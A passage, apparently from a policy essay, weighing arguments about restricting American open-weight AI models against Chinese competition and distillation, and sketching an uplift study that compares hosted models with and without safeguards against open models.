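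Opponents of restrictions on American open models use a version of the same argument. Just Security published an argument that ending development of these models would probably not slow China and would send the rest of the world to Chinese models. This assumes that Chinese companies will keep publishing their best work, which Beijing could stop. It also assumes that controls on hosted models don't affect the quality of open ones. If Amodei is right that distillation keeps Chinese developers within a few months of the frontier, a hosted provider that prevented distillation would lower *l* as well as *r*.

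Researchers could measure part of the effect by giving people of similar skill the same harmless stand-in tasks. One group would use a hosted model with safeguards, another the same model without them, and a third an open model on hardware they could realistically obtain. The differences between the groups would give estimates of *h*, *r* and *l* for each task. The share of users who switch is harder to measure. A provider can count the users it bans but can't see what they do next, so investigators would have to rely on evidence from seized computers and court cases, which cover only the people who were caught.
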